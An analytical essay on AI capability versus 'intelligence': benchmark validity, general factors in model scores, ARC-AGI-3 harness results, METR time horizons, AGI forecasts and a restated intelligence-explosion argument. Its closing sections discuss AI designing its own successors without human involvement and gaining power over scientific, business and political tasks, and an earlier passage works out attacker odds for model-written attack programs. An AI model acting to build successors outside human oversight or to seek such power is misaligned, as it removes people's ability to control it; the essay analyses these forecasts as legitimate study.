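Some researchers define "capability" differently from Harding and Sharadin. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) defines it as a detailed specification of how a model should behave, and recommends measuring how often the model falls short. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test questions, so one wrong answer, which may be an accident, does not show that a capability is missing.

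These definitions can conflict. Suppose a model would write a working computer virus if it tried, but it always refuses. Harding and Sharadin would say it has the capability. Someone who looks for a stable pattern of performance, or who uses the model's success rate to place it on an ability scale, would find only refusals and record a failure. An engineer whose specification requires the model to refuse would record a success. Two people could agree on everything the model does but disagree about whether it has the capability, which is the kind of verbal dispute that people hoped to avoid by dropping "intelligence".

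They could also disagree about how often a model must succeed. Zhou and colleagues chose 50 percent, following a convention in psychological testing. A nurse who needs to know a dose cannot rely on a system that is right half the time, but an attacker can manage with a much lower success rate. If a model writes a working attack program in 18 percent of attempts, ten independent attempts have about an 86 percent chance of producing at least one, and the attacker can run each program to see whether it works. A claim that a system can do something is incomplete without a success rate and the number of attempts.

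### Do benchmarks measure what their names promise?

A benchmark with a name like "reasoning" raises the same question of construct validity as an intelligence test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at six leading conferences. Twenty-nine specialists recorded how each article defined its subject, chose its questions and scored the answers.

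About 78 percent of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, so only about two-fifths of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. More than a sixth of the benchmarks tested "reasoning", which is broad for a supposedly specific capability. Terms such as "harmlessness" were no clearer. Psychologists had a similar problem defining intelligence in 1921.

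Fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers often could not tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance. Just over half gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

A benchmark can mislead even when its questions look sensible. Many developers test their models on the AIME, a mathematics exam for American school students. Students may not use calculators, so the exam uses numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers. Other benchmarks require answers in a strict format, so a model can solve a problem and still lose the point for getting the format wrong.

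The review's exact percentages are less certain than they look because they depend on judgement. When two specialists assessed the same article, they agreed only moderately, averaging .52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But Zhou and colleagues found similar faults by a different method. By their ratings, a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Several tests of reasoning about time cover too narrow a range of difficulty to distinguish a good model from a very good one.

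### Correcting a narrow term

Someone who favours specific names can accept all this and still argue that a bad test of a narrow capability is easier to fix than a bad test of intelligence. Bean and colleagues' advice supports this argument. They recommend that benchmark makers define precisely what they are measuring, state what does not count (repeating a memorized answer is not reasoning, for example) and test each component separately. If a benchmark requires knowledge it is not meant to measure, its makers can test that knowledge first and adjust the scores.

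BERT, a language model from 2018, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues suspected that it was using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. "The doctor paid the actor" shares all its words with "The actor paid the doctor", but does not follow from it. McCoy and colleagues wrote new examples in which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, and BERT's performance dropped. They could write these examples because people agreed on what it means for one sentence to follow from another.

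The reply works less well for broader terms. If a model fails a new test of reasoning, its developer can say that the test measures something else, as Trabue did when he insisted that the hotel housekeeper was intelligent whatever her score. Replacing "intelligence" with "reasoning" therefore helps less than replacing it with "detecting whether one sentence follows from another". But broad terms can also be corrected through testing, as psychologists have refined g by checking it against new sets of tests.

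The best test of the most dangerous capabilities may be too dangerous to run. Harding and Sharadin say that standard benchmarks do not suit some capabilities, such as synthesizing new pathogens, because it would be dangerous to develop a model that might have them. Evaluators can instead test a model's knowledge of biology or its help with harmless laboratory work. Experts then have to judge how far those results apply to a real weapon, and Anthropic has to use that judgement to decide whether a model has crossed the CB-2 threshold.

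## What a list of capabilities leaves out: general performance, learning and forecasts

A hospital may know how well an AI model does arithmetic, recalls medical facts and searches long notes. The hospital can't tell from this how the model would do at a job it hasn't been tested on, how quickly it would master a new procedure, or what next year's models will be able to do. People who want to keep a general term, whether "intelligence" or "general capability", can argue that it helps answer all of these questions and that a list of separate abilities does not.

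### Scores that rise together

A model's chemistry score is a guide to its programming only if the two abilities are related. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for such relationships in the public scores of 591 models on 12 tests of abilities such as mathematics, history and common sense. Every test correlated positively with every other, as mental tests do in people. The average correlation was .73, compared with about .45 to .50 in people. The researchers extracted a general factor from the correlations, much as psychologists extract g. It accounted for 66 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people.

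Later studies mostly agree. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 percent, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

Researchers agree less about whether one factor is enough. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70 percent of the variation to the first factor, but reports statistical support for up to three. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) describes three factors of more equal size in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks: comprehension, predicting the next piece of text, and reasoning. Another team counted eight factors. The number depends partly on the tasks, since few other studies tested text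 prediction, and partly on the rule for deciding when a factor is too small to keep.

A strong correlation is also less useful for prediction than it sounds. If a general index correlates .9 with scores on a new programming benchmark, it accounts for 81 percent (.9²) of the variation in those scores and leaves 19 percent unexplained. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing the average for every model will typically be off by about 20 points. Using the index reduces the typical error to 20 × √.19, or about 9 points. With a correlation of .73, the typical error would be about 14 points.

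The index helps less when a buyer is choosing among the leading models, because they differ less. If their index scores vary only a third as much as those of all models, the correlation in this example drops from .9 to about .57. The index then leaves two-thirds of the variation in programming scores unexplained, so that buyer should test the models on programming.

### One number for many benchmarks

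Models from different years are harder to compare, because they have often been tested on different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0 percent on a hard benchmark, and a good model and an even better one both score 100 percent on an easy one. Developers then stop using the easy benchmark, so the newest models may have no score on it.

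The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams. The method assigns each model a number for capability, and each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for steepness. An S-shaped formula uses these three numbers to calculate the model's expected score on the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues' scales use the same formula to link ability and demand, but for a single question instead of a whole benchmark. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results.

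This makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. In an invented example, an old model scores 27 percent on an easy benchmark and a middling model scores 73 percent. On a hard benchmark, the middling model scores 27 percent and a new model scores 73 percent. If the steepness is 1 for both benchmarks, the difference between 27 and 73 percent corresponds to two units of capability. The new model is therefore four units above the old one, and the formula predicts that it would score 95 percent on the easy benchmark, which it was not tested on.

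Epoch then rescales the units. On the resulting scale, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167.

The index's ranking is more trustworthy than the distances between its scores. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the EA Forum, compares the index to IQ because the size of a point in both depends on assumptions in the statistical model. A rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 150 to 160.

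The method also assumes that one scale is enough, and it would give every model a number even if that were false. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested this assumption on 96 models and settings with complete scores on 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or long tasks with software tools. By the usual statistical check, one factor was enough, and the four did not form a factor of their own. Zhu then hid each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. Three factors predicted slightly better than one, by about 4 percent of the variation in scores, but this reversed under two other prediction methods, which fitted the data less well. One number therefore captures most, but not quite all, of what these benchmarks have in common.

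### Why the scores might rise together

The models in these studies are much less independent of one another than people who take mental tests. Krakauer notes that the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that companies try to improve their models' scores on well-known benchmarks. Many models are also variants of one another. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed most of them because they were near-duplicates or no longer available, although larger samples gave similar results.

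Newer models are better at almost everything, which makes any two benchmarks correlate. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the share fell by 15 points. The factor is therefore still present among models of the same age, though it is smaller.

Model size could also explain why scores on different tasks correlate. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found a dominant factor in results on 19 reasoning and language tasks, and larger models scored higher on it. After he removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from .64 to .48. He concluded that researchers who extract such a factor have mistaken size for a capability.

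That conclusion goes too far. Size may be one reason some models do better at most things, but explaining general performance does not show that it doesn't exist. The remaining correlation of .48 is also about as high as the correlation between people's scores on mental tests. Kearns preferred a statistical model in which two large factors replaced the dominant one, but a version that ignored size split the scores in nearly the same way. The split therefore came mainly from how he rescaled the scores, not from taking size into account.

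Krakauer thinks models have begun to specialize. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77 percent among those from the next six months. Each group had just seven models, so this is weak evidence. He also found that after he removed the first component, what remained of the benchmark scores mostly correlated negatively, at −.24 on average. He took this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the first component gives his five benchmarks almost equal weight, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero. Five such quantities that vary equally have an average correlation of −1/4 whether or not abilities compete.

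The choice of benchmarks raises a more serious doubt. None of Ilić and Gignac's tests measured spatial ability, which is one reason they did not call their factor artificial general intelligence. A company that wants a robot to load a dishwasher can learn little from a factor extracted from written questions.

Someone who wants to drop the word "intelligence" can accept all of this and write "average performance on these benchmarks", so that readers know which tests were used. Epoch mostly writes "general capability", although it remarks, when explaining the index's curves, that "a little extra intelligence goes a long way". Such substitutes support changing the word but not replacing the general idea with a list, because "average performance" is itself a general measure, and it is useful only because the abilities on the list tend to correlate.

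### Skill and learning

Ilić and Gignac had another reason for avoiding "intelligence". They thought the models might be showing achievement or expertise rather than intelligence, like a student who has memorized the textbook. The AI researcher François Chollet had based a definition of intelligence on this distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player yet be unable to learn draughts. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed.

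Suppose two programs both process insurance claims with 95 percent accuracy, but one needed fifty examples to learn the work and the other needed a million. They would look the same on a list of present capabilities, but the first would probably adapt faster when the insurer changes its forms.

Chollet published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test this kind of learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. AI models can now solve almost all the original puzzles. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related problems.

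The third version, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what the goal is, and then reach it. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, humans could solve all of them, while the best AI model scored about 0.5 percent. The paper described the third version as the only benchmark of its kind on which AI models were not already scoring near the maximum.

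It did not remain so for long. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one test harness and 99.9 percent with another, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The foundation's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The foundation also varied how much reasoning the model did before acting:

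| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did much better with no extra reasoning in the second harness than with maximum reasoning in the first. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent, still a very large gain. OpenAI had described the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after changing the same kinds of settings for Sol.

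The games also measure how many actions a player needs, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates with learning efficiency. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark.

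These results are strong evidence against the claim that AI models can only repeat what they have practised. They don't settle how efficiently Astra learns in Chollet's sense, because they count only the actions taken during a game, and Chollet also wanted to include what the model learned in training. People bring years of experience to a new game too, but nobody has a good way to compare that experience with a model's training. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people have to learn.

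### Can learning go on the list?

An advocate of specific names can reply to Chollet by adding learning to the list. "Needs fewer actions than a typical successful player to solve an unfamiliar grid game" is a specific capability, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that researchers can measure it. This description is better than calling Astra intelligent, because an employer can see from it what the model learned and under what conditions. A model that quickly learns a grid game may need far more help to learn how a particular law firm drafts its contracts.

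But the insurer in the earlier example does not know what next year's forms will look like, so it cannot ask for a test of learning those forms. It wants a program that learns most kinds of clerical work quickly. "Learning efficiency" then covers an open-ended range of tasks, and anyone who uses the phrase has to choose a sample of tasks and assume that the results carry over to the rest. Testers have the same difficulty with "intelligence". The narrower term is still an improvement, because it separates learning from existing knowledge and because people can check the assumption by adding new kinds of task.

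Another reply is that a model has no fixed ability to list. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that the ability to perform a task belongs to an agent together with its context. They compare it to lighting a bulb, which takes a battery, a wire and a socket together. In their main example, three men have Alzheimer's disease. Notto finds his way around Manhattan with a notebook. Otto has no notebook but eventually reaches a museum because the streets form a grid. Wotto loses his phone on a hike in the woods and cannot get back to his car. Barack and Jaegle therefore count the notebook and the grid as part of the ability to find the way, but they exclude things that people need for every kind of task, such as oxygen.

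Astra's two scores fit this view well, as does a further experiment in which it could write and run its own code while playing. For one maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs for finding routes, fighting and predicting patrols. ARC Prize says such results describe the model and its tools together. Krakauer compares testing a model without its tools to testing literate people without letting them write anything down.

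The evidence gives less support to Barack and Jaegle's stronger conclusions. They hold that nobody can compare the intelligence of agents in general, and that g measures only how people do on tests in classroom-like settings. Yet Sol and Astra scored 7.8 and 62.7 percent on the same games with the same Standard harness, so the difference came from the models. The general factor of AI benchmarks is also evidence that the better model in one context will usually be better in many others, although most of those contexts are tests.

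They also argue that AGI in the strict sense is impossible. If someone built a machine that was better than the smartest human at every task, people would by then have better tools, including the machine itself, so comparing it with people as they are now would be unfair. But an employer deciding whether to keep a translator can instead compare the machine alone with the machine and the translator working together. If the translator adds nothing, the machine has outperformed him in the sense that affects his job.

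### Milestones without "intelligence"

People who plan for future AI need to refer to systems that nobody has built, so they cannot test those systems to list their capabilities. They can instead define a milestone by its effects. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Applying this definition doesn't require deciding whether a system thinks or understands. Many narrow programs could meet it together, and a very capable system would not meet it if its owner never switched it on.

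But AI's effects also depend on prices, laws and how quickly businesses change. Two people who expect identical AI systems in 2030 could give different dates for transformative AI because one of them expects hospitals and banks to adopt the systems slowly. An industrial revolution is also hard to recognize until it is well under way, so "transformative AI" is a poor trigger for precautions.

Other forecasters name a kind of work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "automated coder" for an AI system that could do all the programming at a leading AI company. OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern". This system does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security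 reported that month that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. "Automated" can cover different amounts of human help, so forecasters need to specify how much they allow.

The evaluation organization METR measures AI progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. It finds out how long skilled people take to do tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt them. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds on half its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. By May it was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

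The time horizon makes a forecast easy to state without the word "intelligence". A working month is about 167 hours, or 16 hours doubled about 3.4 times. METR evaluated Mythos Preview in March 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, as several groups estimated this year, it will reach a working month in spring 2027. If it doubles every seven months, close to the average since 2019, it will do so in early 2028. Both dates assume that the horizon was exactly 16 hours in March and that the trend continues.

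But the time horizon is also a general measure. It puts debugging, data analysis and computer security on one scale, though a model may do well on a long task of one kind and fail a short one of another. Someone who prefers it to "intelligence" is still summarizing many abilities, but more clearly.

### Disagreements about words and about the world

Forecasts published in 2026 appear to disagree by decades. The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). In May, The Decoder reported an estimate from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

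| Milestone | What it requires | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | One system passes a harder Turing test, exams and programming tests, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| A successor built by AI (Clark) | AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
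| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI is better than nine in ten professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The institute's dates are medians that assume AGI arrives before 2100, which its experts thought 80 percent likely.

The four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates is probably due mostly to the definitions. Both questions drew nearly two thousand forecasters, but only the second requires a robot to assemble a model car. Two people who argued about "when AGI arrives" by quoting different dates would be having a verbal dispute. The experts and superforecasters, by contrast, answered the same question, so their three-year gap reflects different expectations.

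Clark's estimate and the experts' are harder to compare. Both could be right, because a system might be able to build a better AI model and still be a worse lawyer than most lawyers. But anyone who accepts both has to explain why AI that improves itself without human help from 2028 would need another two decades to master office work. Once the definitions are explicit, people can debate possible reasons, such as a need for data that only years of legal practice provide, or a shortage of computer chips.

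Some disagreements are about how fast AI will progress. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that in 2027 AI systems could do tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend in time horizons holds. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, according to an EA Forum discussion of his work. Anthropic and Ord could agree on every definition and still make different forecasts, and measurements over the next two years will help show who is right.

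### An old argument restated

The best-known argument about machines that surpass people seems to depend on the word "intelligence". Chalmers quotes it in *The Singularity* from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind.

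The argument can do without the word:

1. Someone will build an AI system that is better than people at designing AI systems.
2. That system will design another that is better still at designing AI systems, and so on.
3. Each new system will take less time to produce than the one before.
4. Systems that are much better at designing AI will also be much better than people at most other tasks that give people power, such as making scientific discoveries, running companies and persuading voters.
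5. Therefore, soon after the first such system, there will be systems that are much better than people at most of those tasks.

Good's conclusion still follows, but the argument now clearly assumes a lot. The pace depends heavily on the third step. If the first successor takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, five successors arrive in about 23 months. If each later one instead takes 20 percent longer because the easy improvements are gone, the same five take more than seven years. The phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests that the time between successors will shrink, but the phrase is not a reason to expect this.

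The fourth step relied most on a general term. If a machine is described as "more intelligent", readers will assume that it is better at persuading voters as well as at designing software. In the restated version, somebody has to show that these abilities go together. The general factor found in AI benchmark scores is some evidence that they do, but it describes models that people trained on a wide range of text for a wide range of uses. A system that repeatedly redesigned itself to be good at AI research might become lopsided, as a chess program is.

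"Most other tasks" is also ambiguous because, as Barack and Jaegle point out, there is no agreed way to count tasks. Driving could be one task or a thousand, so a critic and a defender could each choose the count that suits them. The Forecasting Research Institute partly avoids this problem by counting occupations. The restated argument partly avoids it by naming tasks that give people power, so a machine could satisfy it without learning other tasks, such as folding laundry.

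Part of the argument becomes stronger when it names specific abilities. Designing AI systems requires writing and testing complicated software, and a system that does this far better than people is likely to be very good at finding flaws in other people's software too. Banks and power companies would have reason to worry about that even if the system could not persuade voters.
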